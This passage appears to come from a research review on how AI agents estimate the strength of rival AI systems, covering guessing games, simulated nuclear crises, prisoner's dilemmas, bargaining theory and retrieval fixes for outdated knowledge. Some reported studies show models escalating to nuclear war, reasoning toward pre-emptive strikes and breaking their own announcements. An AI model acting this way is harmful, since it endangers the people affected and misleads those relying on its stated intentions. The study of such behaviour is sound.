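Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes, because all the slopes are below 1. When a change was really worth two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. A slope below 1 doesn't by itself show the same error as underrating a much stronger rival, because any forecaster with incomplete information should keep its predictions closer to the average. If a forecaster uses its information perfectly, this slope equals R². Opus's slope of 0.61 is above its R² of 0.49, so when it predicted a change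 of one standard deviation, the real change averaged 0.49/0.61, or 0.80. Its predictions were therefore somewhat too large for the information it had, and the same calculation shows this for the other four models.

The models did not favor their own ideas. A model's predictions for its own ideas were only 0.01 standard deviations higher than the other predictors' for the same ideas, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.08. This fits the evidence that self-preference in grading comes largely from style and labels, since predicting a score depends less on taste. The experiments did not test for bias toward ideas from a model's own family or vary the knowledge cutoff, though a later cutoff would probably add little for competitions that ended long ago.

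A statistical forecast can do without a language model's judgment altogether. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted benchmark scores in two steps. They first fitted a straight line from a frontier model's release date to its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard now called Arena, and then an S-shaped curve from that rating to the score:

Elo = c × release date + d

score = 1/(1 + e^(−(a × Elo + b)))

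The curve keeps scores between 0 and 1 and flattens near the top, where a stronger model has little left to gain.

They tested the method on 38 models by fitting it to earlier releases and predicting later ones. For frontier models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from the date. Replacing Elo with a summary of results on other benchmarks reduced the error to 8.2 points, but that requires test results for the models being predicted. When Kim and Moon's models predicted their own accuracy, they were off by 22 points without a record and 12 with one. The tasks and error measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but predictions from a line and a curve seem at least competitive with a model's predictions of its own accuracy.

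The purchasing agent needs only Carbon's release date and a table of older ratings to make this forecast. The forecast also accounts for progress, which an outdated memory leaves out. But it describes the best models of a given date, so it would overrate a cheap or specialized opponent released that day. It can also miss a change in how models work, as the late-2024 judges did, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that it might be too conservative because it ignores the gains from longer reasoning.

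An agent could start from such a forecast and adjust it as it sees its opponent work. Kim and Moon's results give this some support. Combining the record with the average of other models reduced the error from about 9 points to 6 with 15 graded answers per task, and from 25 points to under 8 with only two. The general forecast therefore helps most early on, when the agent has seen almost nothing of its opponent.

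## What models assume about opponents in games

The purchasing agent has to assume something about how its opponent will reason and act before it has seen any of Carbon's work. Researchers can study such assumptions with games in which the best move depends on what the other players do, because a player's move, or its forecast of the others' moves, is evidence of what it expects from them.

### Counting steps of reasoning

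In Kim's game of guessing two thirds of the average, a player who takes k steps of reasoning, starting from opponents who choose at random, guesses

g = 50 × (2/3)^k

Each guess is the best reply to players who take one step fewer, so someone who guesses 15 after three steps is playing as if the others took two.

A single guess doesn't show whether a player stopped reasoning because of what it expects of the others or because it could go no further. A player that can manage only two steps of reasoning will guess 22 against anyone. An earlier experiment, *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), used a prompt that describes the other players as human, so a guess under that prompt alone doesn't show what a model expects of another AI system.

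Kim dealt with this by changing only the description of the opponents. Each of the 28 models, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, made 50 guesses against "humans", 50 against "other AI models" and 50 against "AI models like you", for 4,200 trials in all. If a model's guess changes with the description, that must reflect a different assumption about how the opponents will play. The opponents were imaginary, so the models received no feedback on their guesses. The table gives the median guesses of seven models.

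| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sonnet 4.5, the model behind the purchasing agent, made a guess against humans that corresponds to about two steps of reasoning by the model and one by the humans. Its guess against other AI models corresponds to about four steps of its own and three by them. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, guessed 0 against AI opponents. GPT-4.1 nano guessed 0 against everyone, including humans, but 0 is also the textbook answer to a famous puzzle, so a model can give it without any view of its opponents.

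### Does "like you" mean "better"?

Kim concludes that the 21 models that told opponents apart rank themselves as most rational, other AI models next and humans last. The evidence that models expect more reasoning from AI than from humans is strong, because 23 of the 28 models tested guessed significantly lower against other AI models than against humans.

The evidence that they rank themselves above other AI models is much weaker. Among the 21, the median difference between the guesses against "other AI models" and against "AI models like you" was zero, and the mean difference was 1.15 points. Twelve of these models had a median guess of 0 against other AI models, so their medians could not go lower against "AI models like you". Among the other nine, the mean difference was 2.7 points.

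The choice of models also makes the ranking look more consistent than it is. Kim's criteria excluded any model whose median guess was higher against "AI models like you" than against other AI models. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed by half a point, and Flash-Lite by 12 points. With all 28 models included, the mean difference falls from 1.15 to 0.45, mostly because of Flash-Lite.

The twelve models at 0 were selected by their median guesses, so their average guesses are better evidence. Eleven of the twelve had a lower average against models like themselves. GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.10 to 0.86, while o1 guessed 0 every time. The words "like you" seem to move guesses toward 0.

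But a model can respond this way without rating itself above other AI systems. "Other AI models" may include weak ones, which would raise the average. A model that has reasoned its way to 0 has good reason to expect the same answer from models like itself, even if it believes some other systems are stronger. The purchasing agent, for example, could predict a copy of itself perfectly and still consider Carbon the better negotiator.

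Kim calls the ability to adjust a guess to the type of opponent "self-awareness". That label seems too strong, because a model doesn't need knowledge of itself to believe that computers calculate better than people. Kim's criteria also don't require a significant difference between guesses against "other AI models" and "AI models like you". By these criteria, o1 is self-aware with guesses of 0 in both conditions, while Gemini 2.0 Flash is not, because its medians were 10 and 10.5.

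The exact wording of the prompts is also unclear. The prompts in Kim's methods section refer to "other AI models" and "AI models like you", but the results section describes the opponents as "advanced AI models" and "advanced AI models like you". The word "advanced" hints at the opponents' ability, so if the models' prompts contained it, some of the drop toward 0 may be a response to that word.

### A guess of 0 overrates the other models

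The models were themselves examples of AI players, so their guesses show how accurate their expectations were. According to Kim's summary, the 21 models guessed 5.39 on average against other AI models, so the best guess for someone joining a large group of them would be about 3.6. The average for all 28 models was 8.6, which makes the best guess about 5.8. A model that guesses 0 overestimates how many steps of reasoning the other models take.

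If the 21 models played one game together, each choosing its median guess against other AI models, the average would be about 4.0 and the target about 2.7. GPT-4, which came out in 2023, would win with a guess of 1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would come second with 5. The twelve models that guessed 0, including GPT-5 and o3, would tie for third. GPT-4's guesses varied widely, with a mean of 5.1, so its win would owe a lot to luck and wouldn't show that it understood its opponents best.

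In this game, the stronger models typically err by overrating other AI systems. This is evidence against a general tendency to underrate AI opponents, at least in models from late 2025. Models could still underrate Carbon, because the game only showed them overrating the rationality of unnamed models, in a puzzle that all of them had probably seen in training.

### People also expect AI players to be rational

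In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the same game for money in groups of three, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models, and the share of students who guessed 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. The students had expected far more reasoning than the models showed, since ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Claude (Claude 2) had both chosen 50.

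Their mistake cost them almost nothing. If both models choose 50 and the student chooses g, the target is

(2/3) × (50 + 50 + g)/3 = (200 + 2g)/9

The student wins with any guess below 50, because that guess is closer to the target than the models' guess of 50. If the student guesses 0, for example, the target is 22.2, which is 22.2 from the student's guess and 27.8 from the models'. A player can badly misjudge its opponents and still win, so a win is poor evidence that it judged them correctly.

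The students also gave different reasons for the same guess. Of the eleven who chose 0 against the models, six expected the models to reason their way to 0, which is a belief about ability. Four expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would choose 0 and share the prize, which is a belief about intentions. Kim saved the models' written reasoning along with their guesses, so researchers could also sort the models' guesses by the reasons behind them.

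The difference between 29 and 23 may partly reflect practice, because every student played against people first. In the three of four sessions where students had played several other versions of the game before this one, the difference was 4.1 points and not statistically significant.

### Forecasting a rival's aggression

Payne's simulated nuclear crises measure a different kind of expectation, a model's forecast of its rival's next action. Both leaders moved at the same time, so each model had to make this forecast before choosing its own action. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender (−95) through all-out conventional war (100) to strategic nuclear war (1000). The models received a description of each action but not its number. They also received the rival's announcements and actions from the last five turns and a longer record of its worst deceptions.

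The briefings described two fictional leaders: a young, cautious president and an experienced premier known for unpredictable and dramatic behavior. The briefings that Payne prints don't indicate that the rival is an AI system, let alone which one. A forecast therefore shows what a model expects from a character with a certain profile and track record, rather than, for example, what GPT-5.2 expects from Claude.

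GPT-5.2 described the premier, played by Gemini, as erratic, with "dangerously high risk tolerance". The briefing on the premier already calls him erratic and rates his risk tolerance as dangerously high, and GPT-5.2 referred to the "leadership profile", so at least part of its assessment came from the briefing. Payne, however, presents such assessments as largely accurate and as having emerged organically.

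The table shows how accurate the forecasts were. A positive number in the third column means that rivals acted more aggressively than the model had forecast.

| Model | Average size of error | Average of actual minus forecast | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

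Payne's table covers all 21 games, but the main text gives Claude's figure of 85 as its error in games without a deadline. Either way, these errors are hard to interpret because the steps on the ladder are so uneven. A model is off by 77 points if it forecasts a diplomatic protest and the rival launches a full-scale conventional assault, but by 100 if it confuses the two highest levels of nuclear threat. The averages therefore depend mostly on the nuclear turns.

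Each model also had different opponents to forecast. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's average action was 78 points, compared with 187 for Claude and 183 for Gemini. GPT-5.2's restraint probably made it easier to forecast, which helped its rivals' scores but not its own. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time, so it was difficult for the other two to forecast.

GPT-5.2's tendency to expect too little aggression may partly reflect these more aggressive opponents. Payne interprets it as wishful thinking and projection, meaning that GPT-5.2 assumed its rivals reasoned as it did. When Claude went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control. Claude's behavior looks deliberate, however, because it mostly kept its word at low levels of escalation but exceeded its announcements 70% of the time at middle levels.

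An accurate record of a rival's behavior could also mislead a model. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not followed through, and Claude took this to mean its rival's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then escalated sharply and won. Its median peak escalation was 175 points in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. If the purchasing agent has seen Carbon negotiate only when there was plenty of time, it could make the same mistake on the last day of a tender.

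Each turn, the simulation gave the models the balance of forces, for example that a side had 39% of the conventional power and 57% of the nuclear power. The models therefore didn't need to estimate capability, and these forecasts were about whether the rival would use its forces. The difference mattered, since GPT-5.2 had nuclear superiority in the games without a deadline but lost all four of those it played against other models. Its 43-point error shows that it misjudged how far its rivals would go, not what they could do.

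### Playing well without understanding the opponent

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, examined the reasons that models gave for their moves in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting. Most of the explanations included some view of the opponent, based on its past moves. The number depends on how a view of the opponent is defined. The researchers used two language models to classify the explanations, and one of them, Gemini, counted only those with an explicit hypothesis about the opponent's strategy.

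In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), models that had correctly identified their opponent's strategy were more likely to choose the best action in most of the games. Against an opponent that played tit for tat, copying the other player's last move, the model ended up with the wrong idea of the strategy in almost half of the rounds. The paper also describes a model that increasingly mistook its opponent for one that always defects as mutual defections accumulated. While both sides are defecting, a tit-for-tat player looks exactly like one that always defects, so a model that keeps defecting can help create the record that misleads it.

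Even so, a model can play better without understanding its opponent better. To separate the two, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, used a game of hide-and-seek in which both players choose between two options at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the reverse holds for the hider. A match has 50 rounds. The main opponents are programs with known rules, and the more sophisticated ones model how the other player learns. For these programs the researchers know both the exact probability of the next choice and what the program expects the model to do. They can therefore score three things separately: the points a model wins, its forecasts, and its reports of what the opponent believes. They measured the accuracy of forecasts as

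error = (1/N) Σ (forecast probability − true probability)²

and compared it with the error from always answering 50%.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on which move to make raised its average result against one of the more sophisticated programs from −13.5 to +2.3 points per match as seeker, and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. Another version, which also learned to state the opponent's strategy and likely next move, improved in both roles too. But on six short recorded games, its forecasts had an error of 0.131, higher than the 0.052 from always answering 50%.

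A model's play can improve even if its forecasts are poor, because the best move depends only on which option is more likely. A seeker makes the same choice whether it thinks the opponent is 51% or 99% likely to pick that option. Similarly, the purchasing agent should reject a settlement worth 45% of the prize whether it puts its chances of winning at 50% or 90%, so you can't infer its estimate from its decision.

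GPT-5.4 also had difficulty inferring from past moves what its opponent expected it to do. Its reports had an error of 0.027, about twice the error from always answering 50%. In a separate test with 54 decisions, Xie and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4's report with the opponent's true belief. The error of its forecasts fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and it chose the best move in 96.3% of decisions, up from 66.7%. GPT-5.4 was much better at using correct information about its opponent than at inferring it. Using the information was fairly easy, since a hider that expects the seeker to pick one option will tend to pick the other.

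Asking a model to think explicitly about its opponent had mixed effects. When GPT-5.4 had to state the opponent's strategy, forecast its move and name the best reply before acting, it gained 9.0 points per match as hider but showed no clear improvement as seeker. With a similar format, Qwen2.5-32B lost about 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider against a program that repeats a winning choice and changes a losing one. The Qwen runs differed in other ways too, so the format may not have caused the whole loss.

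Information about the type of opponent helped a model that had learned to use it. After training on forecasts, Qwen2.5-7B had an error of 0.012 when the prompt gave the opposing program's type and settings and 0.052 when it did not. But these descriptions specified how the program makes its choices. A name such as "Gemini 4 Carbon" provides much less information, especially to a model that has never read about Carbon.

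### Games that name the opponent

To learn how a model rates a particular rival, researchers would need to tell the model which system it faces and vary that information. None of these game studies does this with AI players. Xie and colleagues withhold the opponent's identity in normal play. Barak and Costa-Gomes name ChatGPT and Claude, but only to human players, and they never vary the names. In one condition of Prasad and Nguyen's debates, the models learned that their opponent was equally capable, but they were facing copies of themselves.

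Barak and Costa-Gomes cite an experiment by Agranov and colleagues in which human players of the guessing game chose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates. A similar experiment with language models could name the opponent as GPT-4o in one prompt and Gemini 4 Carbon in another, or keep the name and change the stated rating. If a model's guesses changed with the name while the rating stayed the same, the opponent's reputation would be affecting the reasoning the model expects from it. To measure estimated strength as well, researchers could ask the model to bet privately on who will win, and use the same opponent under every name to keep its real strength constant.

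Models might also ignore such information. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. Those models are now old, and GPT-5.2's use of the briefing on the premier suggests that newer models take more account of such descriptions.

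## Whether the errors add up to underrating current opponents

An old picture of the frontier makes a model underrate a current opponent only if several other things are true as well. The full argument needs five claims:

1. The model's picture of the strongest AI systems is old.
2. The model doesn't add enough progress to bring that picture up to date.
3. It judges its opponent by the old picture.
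4. Its picture of itself is less out of date than its picture of the opponent.
5. Its estimate governs what it does.

No published experiment seems to test all five claims together. The closest is *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), in which models repeatedly chose how much to contribute to a shared pool. In five or six of nine prompt pairings, models contributed different amounts when told they were playing against themselves instead of "another AI agent", though the difference was at most 4 points in the first study. This shows that a description of the opponent can affect play, but a contribution mostly reflects how much a player trusts the others, and a player can distrust an opponent without thinking it weak. So the evidence for the five claims has to come from separate experiments, most of which involve no rival.

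### How much progress models expect

The best-supported claim is that a model's picture of its rivals is out of date. A model may have learned more recent facts than it normally uses. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that showed knowledge of a November 2023 Biden–Xi meeting once its prompt gave that month as its cutoff. Companies also add newer facts to their products' prompts. The Claude app's prompt for a model with a November 2024 cutoff reportedly included who had become president in January 2025, but that fact doesn't update the model's picture of its rivals.

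It is harder to establish whether models expect too little progress. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to predict when particular scientific advances would become public. For advances after their cutoffs, all six models gave dates that were too late on average, by 12.6 months for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9.5 months for GPT-5.4.

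Part of this lateness probably comes from the choice of events. The set contained only advances that had happened by March 2026, and GPT-5.4's cutoff was August 2025, so every true date fell within about seven months of the cutoff. Its guesses could be years too late, as when it guessed November 2029 for a drug research result that came out in December 2025. Even an unbiased forecaster would guess too late on average on such a set, because the advances that took longer than expected aren't in it.

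The models dated advances in AI more accurately than those in most other fields. Their average score was 0.481 for AI, 0.286 for medicine and 0.198 for chemistry, where 1 means the exact month. If every guess had been equally far off, a score of 0.481 would mean an error of about seven months.

One question in the study was directly about AI progress. The researchers told the models that the best score in April 2026 on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, was 79.6%, and asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than every model had predicted. Outdated knowledge of the benchmark can't explain the error, because the models were given the current score. But the score passed 83% only a month after the date in the question, so almost any wrong guess would have been late.

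Together, these results make it likely that models expect somewhat too little progress, but they don't show by how much. The models were also explicitly asked for forecasts, and an agent in a negotiation may not make one.

### What models assume about an opponent they don't know

Whether a model judges its opponent by an outdated picture of AI depends on what it knows about the opponent. Desai and colleagues' best guessers tended to attribute new models' texts to an older model from the same lab, which supports the claim that models underrate current opponents. Two other findings count against it. Many models in Kim's number game assumed that unnamed AI opponents would reason perfectly, and the label studies suggest that a famous name can make a judge overrate the system behind it.

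Prasad and Nguyen's debates give a rough estimate of what models assume about an opponent when they know nothing about it. Opening bets averaged 72.9% against an undescribed opponent, 64.1% against a copy with the "same competence", and 63.9% against a copy that the prompt described as a highly skilled debater.

Under the Elo formula, the first two averages correspond to leads of about 170 and 100 points. The models therefore seem to have rated an undescribed opponent about 70 points lower than one described as their equal. The phrase "same competence" could have lowered the bets just because it suggests even odds, but "highly skilled" doesn't suggest even odds and lowered the bets just as much.

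Individual models varied widely around the average. DeepSeek's chat model fell from 74.6% to 54.6% when the opponent was a copy of itself, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stayed at about 71%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The 70 points may have nothing to do with a knowledge cutoff, because a model could underrate any unfamiliar opponent, old or new.

### Is the model's picture of itself any newer?

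The claim that the errors add up to underrating current opponents is the weakest part of the argument, although the evidence seems at first to support it because models usually overestimate what they can do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them, and every model overestimated it. *Blind Spots* (2026) found the same for agents' command-line tasks. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B did so by 38 points.

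But the outcome of a contest depends on the difference in ability between the two sides. If Qwen3.5-9B would be just as optimistic about a rival's chances on the same tasks, its optimism wouldn't distort the rating gap. Neither study tested whether models are equally optimistic about a rival. Some recent models also err in the other direction, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did on Kim and Moon's image tasks.

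*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that models' reports about themselves are generic, and found no detectable improvement in self-knowledge among more capable models. If a model's idea of itself is mostly an idea of language models in general, it comes from the same outdated text as its idea of the rival, and both would be out of date by similar amounts.

When models compare their own answers with other models' answers, strong models seem to overrate themselves and weak models to underrate themselves. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 estimated its win rate against other models at 73%, when its true rate was 66%. Weaker models underestimated their win rates, often because they preferred another model's reasoning even though their own answer was correct. An old agent facing a new one is usually the weaker side, so this evidence suggests it would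 tend to overrate its opponent, but only once it has the opponent's work to read.

### How two errors can cancel

Suppose model A has a rating of 1500 and its predecessor had 1400. A's opponent, B, has 1600, and B's predecessor had 1450. The table shows A's estimate of its chance of winning, depending on which of the ratings it uses are out of date.

| What A has out of date | A's rating of itself | A's rating of B | A's believed chance of winning |
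|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1500 | 1600 | 0.36 |
| B only | 1500 | 1450 | 0.57 |
| Itself only | 1400 | 1600 | 0.24 |
| Both | 1400 | 1450 | 0.43 |

A underrates B by 150 points and itself by 100, so its estimate of the gap between them is off by only 50. In general, A overrates its chances against B if B has improved more since the version A bases its estimate on than A has improved on its own predecessor.

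Correcting only one of two errors can make the estimate worse. A model with both ratings out of date puts its chances against B at 0.43. If it is then told its own true rating but not B's, its estimate rises to 0.57, further from the correct 0.36.

### Mutual optimism

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in 1973 that most nations entered wars with unjustified optimism. As quoted in The Sydney Institute's *The Paradoxes of War*, "each of the opposing leaders expected victory", though they could not both win. Political scientists have long studied this explanation of war, which they call mutual optimism.

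Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states fight at all. Fighting is costly, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to it. The same reasoning works for two agents and a contract. Let the prize be worth 1, let p_A and p_B be each side's believed chance of winning, and let c_A and c_B be what a contest costs them. A expects p_A − c_A from a contest, so it accepts a share x only if x is at least that large. B gets 1 − x and accepts only if this is at least p_B − c_B. A suitable x therefore has to satisfy

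p_A − c_A ≤ x ≤ 1 − p_B + c_B

and such an x exists only if

p_A + p_B ≤ 1 + c_A + c_B

If the two sides agree about the odds, the chances they give themselves add up to 1 and a deal is always possible. No deal satisfies both if they disagree by more than their combined costs.

Suppose B correctly believes that its chance of winning is 0.64, and a contest reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. B then insists on at least 0.59, which leaves at most 0.41 for A. If A has one outdated rating and believes its own chance is 0.57, it insists on at least 0.52, and no deal is possible. If A has two outdated ratings and believes its chance is 0.43, it accepts anything from 0.38, so a deal is possible, as it is when A correctly believes 0.36 and accepts anything from 0.31. An agent with two outdated ratings can therefore settle where an agent with one outdated rating fights.

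The limit for A is an estimated 0.46 chance of winning, which means rating B about 28 points above itself. If A rates itself correctly and starts from the 1450 rating of B's predecessor, extrapolating enough means adding at least 78 of the 150 points between that rating and B's.

Bargaining can fail even when one side expects to lose. If A put its chance of winning at 0.47, the two sides' beliefs would still add up to 1.11, which rules out a deal. If each side put its chance at 0.54, both would expect to win, but they could still settle because their beliefs would add up to only 1.08.

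General overconfidence can produce the same failure without any outdated knowledge. If two debaters both made the average opening bet of 72.9%, their estimated chances of winning would add up to 146%. No split would satisfy both unless a contest cost them a combined 46% of the prize. Prasad and Nguyen never offered their debaters a settlement, so nobody knows whether the debaters would have refused one. But a failure to agree is, on its own, poor evidence that either agent has an outdated view of the other.

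### Old against new, and new against new

When an old model meets a new one, the new model's training data may cover the old model's whole record, but the old model's data can't contain anything about the new one. An error by the old model alone is enough to make bargaining fail. Two models of the same age may each have training data only about the other's predecessor, so both can be wrong at once. The table uses the same ratings and costs as before.

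| Situation | A's belief | B's belief | Sum | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A remembers B's predecessor, and B is right about both | 0.57 | 0.64 | 1.21 | No |
| Each knows its own strength but remembers the other's predecessor | 0.57 | 0.76 | 1.33 | No |
| Each judges both models by their predecessors | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.00 | Yes |
| A remembers B's predecessor, and B judges only itself by its predecessor | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.00 | Yes |

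The worst case is two contemporary models that each know their own strength but judge the other by its predecessors. If they also judge themselves by their predecessors, they share the same outdated picture, so they agree exactly about the odds and can settle.

In the last case they also agree, but on the wrong odds, so A gets between 0.52 and 0.62 of the prize although it would win only 36% of contests. This could happen to a model that has read a lot about its older rivals and nothing about itself. Outdated knowledge can therefore reduce the stronger side's share of the prize without causing a contest.

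The purchasing agent could be in either of the two cases that differ only in what B knows about itself. Gemini 4 Carbon came out fourteen months after Sonnet 4.5, so its training data could include many reviews and test results for Sonnet 4.5. The two would fight if Carbon also judged its own strength correctly; otherwise, Carbon's owner would settle for too little.

A's two errors also cancel less over time. A's strength doesn't change after its release, so it goes on underrating itself by 100 points, but each new opponent is further above the rating A assumes. Suppose B's successor arrives with a rating of 1700. A still compares 1400 with 1450 and estimates its chance at 0.43, while its true chance has fallen to 0.24. If the new opponent correctly estimates its own chance at 0.76, the two estimates add up to 1.19 and no deal is possible. An agent could therefore bargain reasonably well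 in its first months and underrate its opponents badly a year later, even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

### Acting on the estimate

This assumes that a model's choices follow from its estimate. Barkan and colleagues provide the best evidence that they do. They offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, so a model should accept a contract when it thinks success is more likely than not. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, but the models did poorly because they overestimated those chances.

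However, the experiment asked for an estimate along with each decision, and stating a number may have made the models more likely to act on it. Some models were also more cautious than their estimates warranted. After a few failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the share of contracts it accepted to about half, though its predicted success rate fell only slightly. An agent like that could settle even when its stated estimate favors a contest.

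Negotiation experiments give less reason to expect models to act on their estimates of opponents. Models have accepted deals worse than no deal, and the agents Cosentino and colleagues studied did not reliably benefit from knowing their partner's preferences. When those agents had to state what they wanted in return for each concession, their individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

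Models also fight for reasons unrelated to underrating their opponents. In Payne's nuclear crises, where both sides knew the balance of forces, no model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when losing badly. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), players chose each period whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. Adding more players raised the share of games that ended in war to 81.3%. In two-player games, much of the models' private reasoning consisted of arguments for striking first as a precaution. A model that attacks because it fears an attack may well think its opponent is strong.

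### Learning from a refusal

A good theoretical objection to mutual optimism is that an opponent willing to fight presumably has reason to expect to win, so a rational agent should lower its estimate of its own chances. Fey and Ramsay (2007) turned this into a proof that war never occurs in equilibrium in a certain class of models. Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that these models unrealistically let either side impose peace on an opponent that prefers war. They argue that without that assumption, a rational side may knowingly risk war to get better terms.

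A model can think its rival has probably improved and still make an offer that only the old version would accept. With the same ratings, suppose A knows its own strength, thinks there is an 80% chance that B is still at 1450 and a 20% chance that B has reached 1600, and can make one final offer. The weaker B would accept 0.38, and the stronger B would demand 0.59. If A offers 0.59, it keeps 0.41 for certain. If A offers 0.38, it keeps 0.62 when B is weaker and faces a contest worth 0.31 when B is stronger, for an average of about 0.56. The low offer is better for A whenever it thinks the chance that B is weaker is more than about a third.

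If A can make a second offer, B's refusal of the first is useful information. If only the stronger B would refuse, A would learn from a refusal that its chance is 0.36, and the two could settle. But the weaker B has a reason to bluff if it expects a better offer after refusing. Fearon considered this incentive to misrepresent strength a main reason states can't simply tell each other how strong they are.

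Suppose a weak B refuses half the time. After a refusal, A's probability that B is strong rises only from 20% to 33%, and A puts its own chance of winning at 0.50. A expects 0.45 from a contest, more than the 0.41 a strong B would leave it, so the two still fight. Overconfidence has the same effect as bluffing, because a refusal is weak evidence of strength if overconfident models also refuse reasonable offers.

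It is also doubtful whether current models update in the right direction. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, average confidence rose by about ten points, to 83.3%, as the debaters read each other's arguments. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended more than 75% confident that they would win, so at least one of them must have been too confident. The AI judges often disagreed about who had won, so the study can't show which debater was wrong in a given case. Reading an opponent's speech is also different from seeing the opponent refuse to settle.

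Models may learn more from losing than from being warned. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, models could see their earlier successes and failures in the context. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 used these to choose fewer contracts and earn more, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many. A purchasing agent that could see the results of its previous tenders might correct itself in the same way, but only after losing a few.

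## Correcting the estimate by retrieval and briefing

The purchasing agent could learn about a rival through retrieval instead of by losing contracts, which is expensive. Retrieval means fetching documents, usually by web search, and placing them in the agent's context before it answers. Or the firm could write the agent a briefing, a set of facts in the prompt such as the date, the agent's own identity and Carbon's test results.

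For retrieval to work, the agent has to notice that it needs current facts, find them, believe them, apply them to the right opponent, and then change its decision. If, for illustration, each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the correction would succeed 59% of the time (0.9^5). A briefing lets the agent skip the first two steps, which would raise the figure to 73% (0.9^3). Real rates probably differ a lot between models, but a correction can fail often even if no single step is hard.

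### Noticing the gap

Nothing in a model's weights marks a fact as out of date. Conffab's talk summary *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era* describes how Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash kept writing code that called defunct Gemini models, so programs broke the first time developers ran them.

Schmid and McDonald (2026), in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, measured how much a briefing fixes this. They gave several Gemini models 117 requests for code that uses Gemini, and counted a request as failed if the code used one of Google's old SDKs, the software packages for building on its models. Without help, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each succeeded on 6.8% of the requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 28%. Schmid and McDonald then gave the models a tool for fetching web pages and a "skill", a short file that lists the current models and SDKs and points to the documentation.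 With these, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 96.6%, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. The older Gemini 2.5 models improved much less.

This is good evidence that current facts can change what a model does, because the test graded the code and not the model's stated beliefs. It doesn't show that models notice on their own when their knowledge is outdated. In the baseline condition they had no tools, so they couldn't have looked anything up. Google's *Gemini API Development Skill* (2026) then tells the model directly: "These rules override your training data. Your knowledge is outdated." Estimating a rival's strength at contract bids also takes judgment, whereas the documentation states which SDK is right.

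With a skill, the model still has to decide whether to open the file. Schmid and McDonald cite work by the software company Vercel in which direct instructions in a file called AGENTS.md could be more effective than skills. Google has since built a second tool, and *Improve coding agents’ performance with Gemini API Docs MCP* (Nguyen, 2026) presents it as a complement to skills.

Models also differ in how often they decline to answer instead of answering wrongly. When Gemini 3 Pro didn't answer correctly on AA-Omniscience, a factual test by Artificial Analysis, 88% of the time it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The figure was 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that nearly always answers will probably search less often when it should.

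### What search adds

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) had models predict benchmark scores, which is close to what the purchasing agent needs to do. Each question described a task and how researchers had tested GPT-4 or GPT-4o on it, but left out the dataset's name and the result. The models predicted the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

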